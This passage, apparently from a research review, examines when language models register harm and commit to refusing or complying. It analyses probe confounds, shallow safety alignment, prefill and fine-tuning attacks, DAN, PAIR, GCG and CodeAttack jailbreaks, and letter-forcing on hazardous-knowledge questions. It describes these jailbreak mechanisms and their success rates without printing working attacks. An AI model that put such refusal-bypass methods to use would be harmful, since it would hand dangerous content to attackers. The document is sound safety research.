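In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found a problem with this method while studying whether models pretrained separately on the same data fail on the same jailbreaks. They took 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, three on each of 25 datasets, and gave them all the same safety training. As a control, they computed a harmfulness direction from the instruction's last token, following Zhao and colleagues.

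In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of that last token explained 97–99% of the variance in the harmfulness reading across prompts. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to define the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Labelling every instruction that ended in a word as harmful would have classified more than 80% of them correctly. In the other four runs, the last token explained only 3–5% of the variance, and Chang and colleagues do not know what the direction measures there.

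The same artefact could produce much of the evidence for early recognition. If the harmful instructions in a study mostly end in words and the harmless ones in punctuation, harmful requests that the model answered would cluster with those it refused, because both end the same way. The pattern would be clearest at the instruction's last token and would weaken at the template tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Fine-tuning the model to comply would hardly affect the pattern. Zhao and colleagues observed all three results and attributed them to harmfulness.

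This doesn't show that Zhao and colleagues were wrong, because Chang and colleagues tested small models from one family and did not repeat the measurement on Llama-2, Llama-3 or Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues may also have used instructions with better-matched endings. Latent Guard's 75% is also hard to interpret, because the same kind of artefact could raise or lower it depending on how the persuasion prompts end. Repeating the clustering with the same final token on every instruction would be an easy way to check.

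Chang and colleagues removed the effect of the last token by comparing each prompt only with others that ended the same way. In the 21 datasets without an exceptional run, the remaining readings from separate runs on the same data still correlated at 0.74 on average, about as strongly as readings of the refusal direction. The readings from separately trained models therefore share something beyond the effect of the last token. It could be harmfulness, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

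Related doubts apply to harmfulness probes in general. *False Sense of Security* found that their accuracy fell sharply on data from other sources. A forum post on the OLMo models, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, warns that a high probe score may reflect differences between datasets that are separable even in an untrained model. Such a model has learned nothing about harm, so a probe that succeeds on it must be using the wording.

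The reply-inversion result largely holds. If the direction encoded only that an instruction ends in a word, it is not obvious how steering along it would change the answer about a cake from "No" to "Certainly". The direction may be a mixture, in which the instruction's ending determines most of what a probe reads and a component for harm produces the effect of steering. In that case, models do represent harm separately from refusal, but reading the direction at the instruction's last token is a poor way to find out when they first register harm.

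There is better evidence for the refusal direction, at least as a cause of behaviour. The instruction's final token explained 19–57% of the variance in the refusal direction's reading at layer 13 and the last prompt token. Differences between two models in this reading helped predict which of them would fail on a given jailbreak, with a correlation of 0.58, and removing the effect of the instruction's final token left that correlation unchanged. The corresponding correlation for the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.14 in absolute value.

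Chang and colleagues also changed the refusal reading directly in one model. Raising it by two standard deviations lowered the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts from 48% to 21%, and lowering it by the same amount raised the rate to 74%. These rates are probably too high because the automated judge misses many refusals. They applied the shift at the last prompt token and at every generated token, so, as with Arditi and colleagues, the result shows that the direction affects refusal but doesn't show when it does so.

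### Matched requests

The confound disappears if the harmful and harmless requests end in the same token. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs that differ only in a key word, such as a question about making a bomb and the same question about making a cake. Both end in a question mark. They ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the harmful version and stored its internal states. They then ran it on the harmless version, replaced the states at one token position over three consecutive layers with the stored ones, and checked whether the model refused the harmless request.

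Replacing states before the key word had no effect because the two prompts are identical up to there. At the key word, replacement caused refusal even in shallow layers because it more or less swaps "cake" for "bomb". At the question mark immediately after it, replacement did almost nothing in shallow layers but had a strong effect in intermediate ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last prompt position. Averages over 40 pairs showed the same pattern, with the effect moving to deeper layers at positions further from the key word.

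This is better evidence for early registration than any of the clustering results because it is causal, doesn't depend on how the request ends, and places the strongest effect within or just after the request, several tokens before the answer. But it doesn't isolate harmfulness. By the intermediate layers, attention may have copied a lot of information about bombs to the question mark, and the replacement transfers all of it. The model could be refusing because the topic has changed, and only later registering that the new topic is dangerous.

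Later tokens cannot alter earlier states, so an attack that adds text after a request leaves these mid-prompt states unchanged. Hu and colleagues trained a detector on these states, without training it on attacks that append optimised nonsense strings. It still caught more than 85% of such attacks, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts. This fits the earlier observation that such strings suppress the refusal signal at the end of the prompt.

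### From early attention to late refusal

We can also ask at which layer a model registers harm. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) studied 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair was a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the chat model made from it. At every layer, they looked separately at what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream.

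They first trained probes to tell harmful from harmless prompts using either the attention output or the MLP output alone. The attention probes did better on average in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made the two groups of prompts easier to separate there, whereas adding the MLP output did not.

To measure refusal, the team converted intermediate states into token scores as if they came from the final layer. With $R$ a set of refusal words, $C$ a set of compliance words and $z_k(h)$ the score that state $h$ gives to token $k$, the evidence for refusal is

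$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{k \in R} e^{z_k(h)} - \log \sum_{k \in C} e^{z_k(h)}.$$

A component "writes refusal" if adding its output to the residual stream raises this quantity, and raises it more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. MLPs wrote more refusal than attention did in all 18 chat models, mostly in the later layers. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution in base models and 64% in chat models.

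Probe accuracy, by contrast, did not systematically rise with post-training. Weng and colleagues conclude that base models already carry readable information about harm, and that post-training mainly trains late MLPs to turn it into refusal. They probed the chat models at the position just before the answer, where the template puts the same token in every prompt, so the confound Chang and colleagues found does not apply directly. They probed the base models at the final input token, where it might apply, so the claim about base models is less secure.

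An intervention supports the link between the two stages. Altering early attention shifted the refusal score at the output. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values undid much more of that shift than restoring later attention did.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad also finds that, at the last token, harmful prompts move steadily further along a learned harm direction through the layers, while harmless ones stay flat or fluctuate. Mohammad points out that the direction is nearly the same whichever random half of the data is used to learn it. However, a quirk of the dataset would be equally stable, because both halves would share it.

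Weng and colleagues' refusal score detects refusal only when it is close to being output. It could therefore miss a signal in a middle layer that leads to refusal but that only later layers convert into words. Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusal by removing directions taken from below the top fifth of the layers, which suggests that much of the cause lies in those lower layers.

A simple classifier can often predict whether a model will refuse from its activation at the last prompt token. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, trained one to estimate whether a model would refuse under greedy decoding. Their system normally generates the first few tokens of an answer to check whether they begin a refusal, but it skips this check when the classifier is confident. The system sorted prompts about as accurately with the classifier as without it.

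No single late component seems to determine whether a model refuses. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) examined harmless requests that a Llama model wrongly refused. The study took the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) from a request the model had answered and inserted it at the final token of a request it had refused. The most effective heads, all in late layers, changed the outcome in only 3 of 49 cases. The paper suggests that refusal is spread over many layers.

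### Concern during the request, refusal during the answer

Probes score a property that the researcher chose in advance. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) instead used a second model, a natural-language autoencoder, to put activations into words. Its verbaliser describes an activation in text, and its reconstructor must rebuild the activation from that description. They applied it to every token as Gemma-3-27B processed and answered 20 unsafe medical requests, such as a request to fabricate trial data, and 20 ordinary clinical questions. Another model, which was not given the requests, labelled each description as neutral, safety concern or explicit refusal.

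Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6. While it was reading, safety concern appeared in 11 of the 14 refused requests and in none of the 20 ordinary questions. Concern was also present in the 6 requests it complied with. Refusal language appeared during reading in 5 of the 14 refused requests. While Gemma was answering, refusal language appeared in all 14 and in none of the 6 it complied with.

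In the race model's terms, the 6 harmful answers look like trigger failures. The descriptions cover every token of the request, so the result doesn't depend on how the request ends.

With only six compliant answers, though, the true rate could be as low as 61% at the 95% confidence level even if concern accompanies all of them. Zero false alarms in 20 ordinary questions is likewise compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The harmful requests were overtly unsafe, and the study used only one model and one layer. Hauke and colleagues also warn that the verbaliser may add information that isn't in the activation. Given an activation about fabricated data, it might comment on ethics whether or not Gemma had registered a problem.

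They infer that the commitment to refuse appears to form during generation, not while the model reads the prompt. The evidence for this half of the result is weaker. Refusal language appeared early in 5 of 14 cases in one group and 0 of 6 in the other, and with groups this small the difference would not be statistically significant. When an answer opens with a refusal, whatever produced that opening was already present at the last position of the prompt. The verbaliser read layer 41 of 62, so it would have missed much of the refusal activity if Gemma produces it mainly in the final quarter of its layers, as the chat models studied by Weng and colleagues do. Once the answer had begun, the words of the refusal were part of the input, which makes them easy to read at any layer.

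One experiment suggests that refusal needs more than a signal in the prompt. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of the network's parts. The paper reports that adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass made refusal words more likely at that layer, but the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Adding the same direction at layer 10 again for every generated token restored refusal, with a recovery score of 0.65 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.78).

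Adding the vector repeatedly is a larger intervention than adding it once, which may explain part of the difference. A vector added at one layer is also a crude substitute for a signal the model built up itself. But the result is consistent with the compliant medical answers. A harm signal can be present when the answer begins and still have little effect on the outcome, unless the model keeps using it to compute each new token.

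## How many output tokens does it take to commit a model to compliance?

A harm signal can affect an answer only while the outcome is still open, so it matters how soon the opening words settle the outcome. Researchers can measure this by keeping the first $k$ tokens of an answer and repeatedly resampling the rest. Let $q_k$ be the share of these continuations that refuse. With no tokens kept, $q_0$ is how often the model refuses the request.

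### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a model nearly always refuses a certain request, but this time its answer has opened helpfully. In this invented example, resampling after each token gives:

| Answer tokens kept ($k$) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share that refuse ($q_k$) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With a threshold $\varepsilon$ for "almost never refuses", the commitment point is

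$$k^* = \min\{k : q_j \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } j \ge k\}.$$

If the refusal rate stays low after token 7, the model commits at token 5 under a 10% threshold and at token 6 under a 5% threshold. Under a 1% threshold, it has not committed by token 7. Compliance becomes more likely than refusal at token 3. The second, third and fourth tokens changed the outcome most, and all three come before the model commits under even the 10% threshold.

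Small samples make these differences harder to detect. While building a monitor for unsafe answers in *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of continuations that a judge model rates unsafe. This share is close to $1-q_k$ but excludes answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. For Qwen3-8B after ten answer tokens, estimates from 16 continuations typically differed by 0.07 from estimates based on 128, and estimates from 8 differed by 0.10.

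Differences this large suggest that ten tokens had not settled every outcome. If all continuations from an opening ended the same way, 8 would give the same estimate as 128. However, the judge misclassified about 6% of answers in a separate test, and errors at that rate could explain much of the disagreement.

The sampling temperature also changes the curve. Howard and colleagues took prompts that seven models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, refuse under greedy decoding, where $q_0$ is 1 by definition. At a temperature of 2, which is unusually high, on average 92% of the sampled answers were still coherent refusals. With ten attempts per prompt, 14.5% to 38% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

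When the model writes the answer itself, $q_k$ can't drift downwards on average, because it is already an average over the tokens that might come next:

$$q_k = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{prompt and first } k \text{ tokens})\; q_{k+1}(v).$$

If some next tokens lower the refusal rate, others must raise it. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) uses the same identity for expected harm. The identity implies that a collapse like the one in the table must be rare. Only 5% of this model's answers fail to refuse, and 97% of the answers that reach a refusal rate of 0.03 are in that group. So at most 0.05/0.97, or about 5%, of its answers can reach that rate. This limit doesn't apply to a prefill, because someone else chooses the tokens, so the refusal rate can collapse every time.

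Researchers can also resample larger units. Yamaguchi and colleagues cut written reasoning at the end of each sentence. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) drew up to 20 candidates for the next step from reasoning models under attack, and even the safest candidate stayed below the paper's safety threshold.

### Where safety training changes the model

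Much of the interest in the first few tokens goes back to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how an answer starts. They compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat models made from them. For each of 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set, they had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer. They then ran these answers through each base model and its chat version and compared the two models' predictions for each next token.

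Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For prompt $x$ and answer tokens $y$, the divergence at position $k$ is

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. If only two tokens were possible, and the chat model gave the refusing token a probability of 90% while the base model gave it 10%, the divergence would be about 1.76.

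In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment. The chat model had learned to begin with a refusal, but once a harmful answer had begun, it predicted the next token much as the base model did.

A second experiment showed that a model needs to learn very little to look safe. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without a supplied opening, 14.4% with "I apologize", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rates were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. A few tokens can therefore nearly commit a model to refusal even if it has had no safety training.

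To test the opposite case, the team supplied the first tokens of the harmful answers and let the chat models continue. Without these tokens, the chat models almost never gave a harmful answer. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack success rate then rose as follows:

| Supplied tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |

The first five tokens had by far the largest effect, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points. But after 40 tokens, 43% of the answers still weren't harmful, so on average the model had not committed by any strict threshold. The model may have been fully committed on some requests and barely affected on others. Only resampling each request separately would show whether this happened.

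The levelling off might also have little to do with refusal, since the base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the same instructions. The exact rates depend on the set-up too. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured 75% with 25 supplied tokens, using a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. (Large tests of supplied openings on other models also give widely varying rates.)

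Qi and colleagues offer this explanation for shallow alignment. People who write example answers for training don't write a harmful opening and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on answers it writes itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening that could be penalised.

Further training could also undo the refusals quickly. Six update steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

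### Later work on shallow alignment

Lyu and colleagues looked for the cause in the base models. They took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token of both responses, given the tokens before it. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and levelled off at around 0.5. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal fairly well once it has begun one.

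This affects training because a well-predicted token teaches the model little. If the correct token has probability $p$ and score $z$, the training loss is $-\log p$, and

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1,$$

which approaches zero as $p$ approaches one. Lyu and colleagues proved that training then concentrates on the early tokens, but their theorem assumes that $p$ is close to one at later positions. At 0.5 the gradient is still half its maximum size, so the argument explains why later tokens change less but not why they would barely change at all. The same study found that a short harmful passage inserted well into a refusal can turn the answer harmful, so commitment to refusal is not necessarily permanent.

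Young's explanation concerns reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm after token $t$. The training signal at that position depends on how strongly the choice of token affects $h_t$, and if every possible token leads to the same expected harm, there is no signal. Young calls the last position that can still change the outcome the harm horizon, which is in effect a commitment point with a threshold of zero. When the penalty for harm is small, the divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most proportional to

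$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big].$$

So training should change the model most at the positions that decide the outcome. If harm in the invented example means the absence of refusal, these are the second to fourth tokens. But the derivation treats each position as having its own parameters. A real language model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the first token could change predictions at the thirtieth.

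The effect seems to depend on when tokens are generated rather than where they appear in the text. *A2D* (2025) studied two versions of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over many steps and need not work from left to right. The divergence between the two versions was high in the earliest steps and soon faded, whichever order the model used.

KL divergence also reflects changes unrelated to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined tokens that the base model favoured more than the safety-trained model did. The most frequent were formatting, punctuation and other structural tokens, so part of the early divergence may come from a change of style.

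Training can make alignment less shallow. Qi and colleagues extended the divergence to later tokens by training on answers that switch from harm to refusal, and papers on newer methods report similar changes. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100, and its method raised the average across three models from 3.3 to 9.0. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, the divergence stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then an explicit decision token. The divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. So the position at which an answer is decided depends partly on what training teaches the model to write first.

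### Following the scores as the answer develops

Resampling at every token is expensive. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, proposed a cheaper way to follow an answer, which they call Temporal Logit Observability. (A logit is a token's score before softmax turns it into a probability.) They wrote one list of words that suggest compliance, such as "Certainly" and "Tutorial", and another that suggests refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot". At each step $t$ they averaged the ten highest scores from each list and took the difference:

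$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t).$$

A positive margin means the compliance words are ahead. The team recorded the margin at the last prompt position, before the model wrote anything, and then at every answer token. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B against three kinds of attack, with 60 harmful requests for each of the 12 pairings of model and attack.

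Raw margins aren't comparable between models, so Park and colleagues put the average for successful attacks on a common scale. Zero is the average for all harmful requests under that attack, and one is the average for harmless requests in the same attack format. These three combinations had nearly equal success rates:

| Model and attack | Attack success rate | Before the answer | During the answer |
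| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, DeepInception (a prompt template) | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, GCG (an optimised string) | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Qwen, DeepInception | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The Llama and Mistral attacks start from similar positions, but once the answer begins, only the successful attacks on Llama look much more like harmless requests. Park and colleagues conclude that attacks with the same success rate can follow different paths.

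The negative figure for Mistral is partly an artefact of the scale, though. In that combination, harmless requests had a lower average margin during the answer (−0.52) than harmful ones (+0.16), so the scale is reversed. The published figures imply that successful attacks exceeded the harmful average on both models, by about 0.70 on Llama and 0.12 on Mistral, so the paths still differ but go in the same direction. The comparison between Llama and Qwen avoids this problem, but on Qwen under this attack, the margin's relationship to the model's internal refusal direction was the opposite of what the method assumes.

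Park and colleagues also report that successful and failed attacks separate within the first five tokens. They measured the separation with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance. Across all 720 attempts, the AUC was 0.680 for the margin before the answer and 0.771 for the average margin over the first five tokens. The average over the whole answer did no better, at 0.758. These figures pool combinations with very different success rates, so they may not show that models commit within five tokens.

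The AUC, calculated within each combination and then averaged, was 0.705 at the last prompt position, 0.717 for the first five tokens of the answer and 0.750 for the whole answer. The first five tokens therefore added almost nothing to the signal present before the answer began. These averages are rough because some combinations had only three to five successful attacks, but they give little support to the idea that the first five tokens are decisive.

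The margin also depends on lists of chosen words, so it can miss or misread a good deal. A model can refuse in words that aren't on the list or in another language. The refusal list includes "dangerous", "rules" and "terms", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. The method also splits phrases into separate tokens and ignores their order, so "Step 1" adds the digit 1 to the compliance list. More fundamentally, the margin describes the next token, but commitment is about how the answer will end. In one of the paper's examples, the scores during an attack on Mistral first became refusal-dominant at token 42, and the model still complied.

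### When only a letter will do

Whether a model complies is sometimes largely settled before it writes the first token of its answer. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B once as multiple choice, with an instruction to reply with only a letter, and once as open questions without the options.

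Llama refused in about 10% of its answers to the open-ended questions, and Qwen in about 1%. In the multiple-choice format, both models almost always chose a letter, even for questions they usually refused in open-ended form. Their accuracy on those questions was about the same as on the others.

The researchers used a tuned lens, which estimates the model's final prediction from each layer's state, to see how the answer developed across layers. In the multiple-choice format, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, while the probability of a token that typically begins a refusal, such as "I", stayed near zero at every layer. On open questions that the models often refused, the probability of such a token rose gradually, over layers 11 to 25 in Llama and 16 to 35 in Qwen.

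The contrast may be slightly exaggerated because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format. A lens trained on prompts that nearly always produce letters could learn to give refusals a low probability at every layer. This wouldn't explain the jump in the correct letter's probability, because which letter is correct depends on the question.

Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that quickly selecting an answer letter suppresses the slower process of refusal. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter scores in Llama. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, while the probability of the refusal token rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. Letter selection therefore seems to compete with refusal,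 but disabling such heads restored very little refusal in Llama and none in Qwen.

The order of events in Llama also fits poorly with the letter winning a race against refusal. At layer 11, open questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice format had a similarity of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. Refusal was therefore already weak at layer 11, before the letter emerged at layer 15. The researchers also measured the similarity four tokens before the position where the model predicts the letter. Later positions can't affect earlier ones, so the prediction can't have weakened refusal there. In the race model's terms, this looks more like a stop process that barely started than one that finished too late.

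The instruction to reply with only a letter seems to reduce refusals. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the refusal token had a probability of about 0.5 when the prompt contained the options but no instructions. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left this probability at 0.34 to 0.52. Adding the instruction to give only a letter reduced it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three different wordings had the same effect.

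Here the format commits the model to comply, since no earlier answer tokens could have done so. This commitment may be weak, however, because a letter chosen from four options reveals much less than an open answer, and safety training may rarely have taught the models to refuse exam questions. Researchers could test this by lifting the restriction after the letter and asking for an explanation. If refusals returned to their usual rate, the format had only suppressed them while it applied. If they stayed rare, giving the letter had itself made the model more likely to comply.

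## Can a model recognise harm only after it has begun to comply?

In most of the experiments so far, the request was plainly harmful, so the stop signal had no delay. Testing a delay requires a request whose meaning becomes clear only once the model has started to answer.

### Harm and refusal signals in the answer

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared signals in the prompt with signals in the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, before building the training method of that name. For the prompt, they followed Zhao and colleagues and used 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests to extract a harmfulness direction from the instruction's last token and a refusal direction from a template token after it.

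For the answer, they averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens. They did this for benign answers to harmless questions, for refusals, and for harmful answers. The models would normally refuse to write harmful answers, so the team obtained them by ablating the refusal direction. With $\bar h$ for the average activation of each kind of answer, the two new directions are

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar h_{\text{refusal}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}.$$

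In Llama, the prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and become less alike in the late layers. At layer 27, each still resembles the corresponding direction from the answer, so the team used that layer to compare three kinds of successful attack. DAN asks the model to play a persona, PAIR uses another model to reword the request repeatedly, and CodeAttack disguises the request as code.

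| Input to Llama | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Both strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Negative | Active | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weaker, but distinct from benign answers |

Chua and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harmful content while generating it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. PAIR is the clearest case, because its harmfulness reading rises during generation from below the level of benign prompts to about the level of plain harmful requests. DAN is different because harm was readable throughout and only refusal was missing.

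The pattern is less consistent than it appears in the table. On Qwen, DAN and PAIR have moderate to high values on both prompt directions in the main comparison, but PAIR's harmfulness reading is below zero in a separate layer-by-layer analysis. In that same analysis on Llama, CodeAttack's refusal reading during the answer turns negative in the late layers, so it is doubtful that refusal returns at all for this attack.

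The prompt readings may also depend on how each prompt ends, as Chang and colleagues found for the same kind of harmfulness direction in small models. A reworded request might look harmless only because it ends in a full stop or in code. PAIR's apparent shift from unrecognised to recognised harm would then be partly due to how its prompts end.

### Does the signal come too late?

According to Chua and colleagues, the prompt has already committed the model to an answer by the time the refusal signal appears in DAN and PAIR answers, so the signal comes too late to redirect it. They did not test this. They cite Qi and colleagues, who studied the first few tokens but did not measure when a signal of harm appears.

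An average over 32 tokens does not show when the signal appears. A signal that is absent for 16 tokens and at full strength for the next 16 has the same average as one that stays at half strength throughout. The first might well appear after the commitment point, but the second is present from the first token, so lateness cannot be the explanation. The team took readings at single tokens to compare attacks, but they chose the token where the readings peaked for each kind of input and reported profiles by layer, not by token position.

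There is also a problem with treating harmfulness and refusal as two signals that both return. Because the average harmful answer appears in both formulas, the two directions are linked. Moving from the average benign answer to the average harmful one changes the two readings in the ratio

$$\frac{\text{change in refusal reading}}{\text{change in harmfulness reading}} = \cos\big(v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}, v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}}\big).$$

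At layer 27 this cosine is 0.69 in Qwen and 0.27 in Llama. In Qwen, an ordinary harmful answer therefore raises the refusal reading 69% as much as it raises the harmfulness reading, even if nothing new is pushing the model to refuse. The overlap probably accounts for much of the returning refusal signal in Qwen and a smaller part in Llama.

The harmfulness direction might simply detect harmful text. The paper's harmful example opens with "Sure" and starts to explain how to make a bomb, while its benign example recommends books on Roman history. These differ in subject, tone and format as well as in harm. *False Sense of Security* shows that such differences can mislead probes trained on prompts. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did about as well as the probes on data similar to the training data. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with harmless content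 but kept the sentence structure, the probes' accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points.

The positive cosines suggest that harmful text isn't the whole explanation, though. They mean that the average refusal scores higher on the harmfulness direction than the average harmful answer, even though a refusal contains no harmful instructions. Both refusals and harmful answers follow a harmful request, so the direction may reflect that request, which every answer token can still access through attention, rather than the model's assessment of what it is writing.

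Other measurements during the answer don't settle the timing either. *JailbreakLens* (2024) tracked signals token by token in Llama-2-7B. When the model refused a plain harmful request, the refusal signal was strong over the first few tokens, but those tokens were already part of a refusal. *One Word at a Time* (2026) studied an attack that builds up an answer a few words at a time, and found that Llama-3.1-8B's internal state moved further from refusal as the words accumulated. This is the opposite of a returning signal, though the study used a different attack and different directions.

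*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) observes that models sometimes add a disclaimer after giving harmful content. It infers that models remain aware of harm while writing, but that the drive for coherent text suppresses this awareness. A disclaimer is weak evidence for this, because a model may have learned to end answers on risky subjects with a warning, whether or not any signal of harm was present earlier.

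### What a token-by-token test would need

Researchers could test whether a model recognises harm late by intervening on the answer one token at a time, as Hu and colleagues did on the prompt. They would take harmful answers from successful attacks and resample from each token to find the commitment point. They would also need to measure recognition of harm at each token, using a direction built from closely matched texts, such as dangerous and safe instructions on the same subject in the same format.

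Researchers would then strengthen the signal at one token, by no more than the model produces on plain harmful requests, and resample the rest of the answer. They would repeat the test with random vectors of the same size to see whether any disturbance that large causes refusals. They would also add the signal to harmless answers to see whether it makes the model refuse everything.

| When the natural signal appears | Effect of strengthening it | Likely explanation |
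| --- | --- | --- |
| After commitment | Causes refusal at early tokens but not at later ones | The signal comes too late |
| Before commitment | Causes refusal at the token where the signal first appears | The signal is too weak |
| Before commitment | Causes no refusal at any token | The signal does not drive refusal |

The remedies also differ, since earlier recognition would help only in the first case. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* restored much of the refusal in one model by adding a harmfulness direction again at every generated token, which hints that late recognition isn't always the problem.

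### How Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised a request from its own answer

The best evidence of late recognition is a case study of one prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which Claude's developer, Anthropic, published on its Transformer Circuits Thread. The prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb" in a letter puzzle. Haiku wrote "bomb", began to explain how to make one, and refused at the start of its next sentence. When asked directly, it refused at once.

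The researchers used attribution graphs, which approximate the model's internal activity with features. Each feature is a pattern that responds to something recognisable, such as a mention of weapons or the end of a sentence. The graph estimates how much each active feature contributed, directly or through other features, to one chosen output token. The researchers checked the graph by turning features up or down and seeing whether the output changed as predicted.

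With the plain request, features for "bomb" and "make" combined into features for making a bomb. These activated features for harmful requests, which promoted "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

In the puzzle, Haiku wrote the word "bomb" before recognising what it meant. Separate groups of features each promoted some of the letters, and the graph shows no point where they combine into the concept of a bomb. The model also had roughly a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which fits this account.

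Haiku didn't refuse even after writing the word. Features related to bombs and features for a request for instructions were now both active, but little connected them. The most plausible harm-related features reached only about 30% and 10% of their levels on the plain request. Haiku produced the next few words, which restated the task, mainly through copying and grammar. The features for making a bomb became strongly active only after that, at roughly 80% of their level on the plain request. Haiku seems to have used its own restatement to identify what the user was asking for.

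To test this, Anthropic's researchers activated one of the bomb-making features earlier than usual, on the first word of the answer. The features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. The bomb-making feature had to be ten times as strong as it naturally became later, so the experiment shows that an earlier signal could cause refusal, but not that one of ordinary strength would. More general bomb features didn't make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength, and raised its probability to at most 6%.

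In terms of a race between complying and stopping, the stop signal is delayed because the recognition point lies inside the answer. The signal arrives only a couple of words before the first usable content, so even a fast stop process would have had little time to act.

### Why Haiku waited for the end of the sentence

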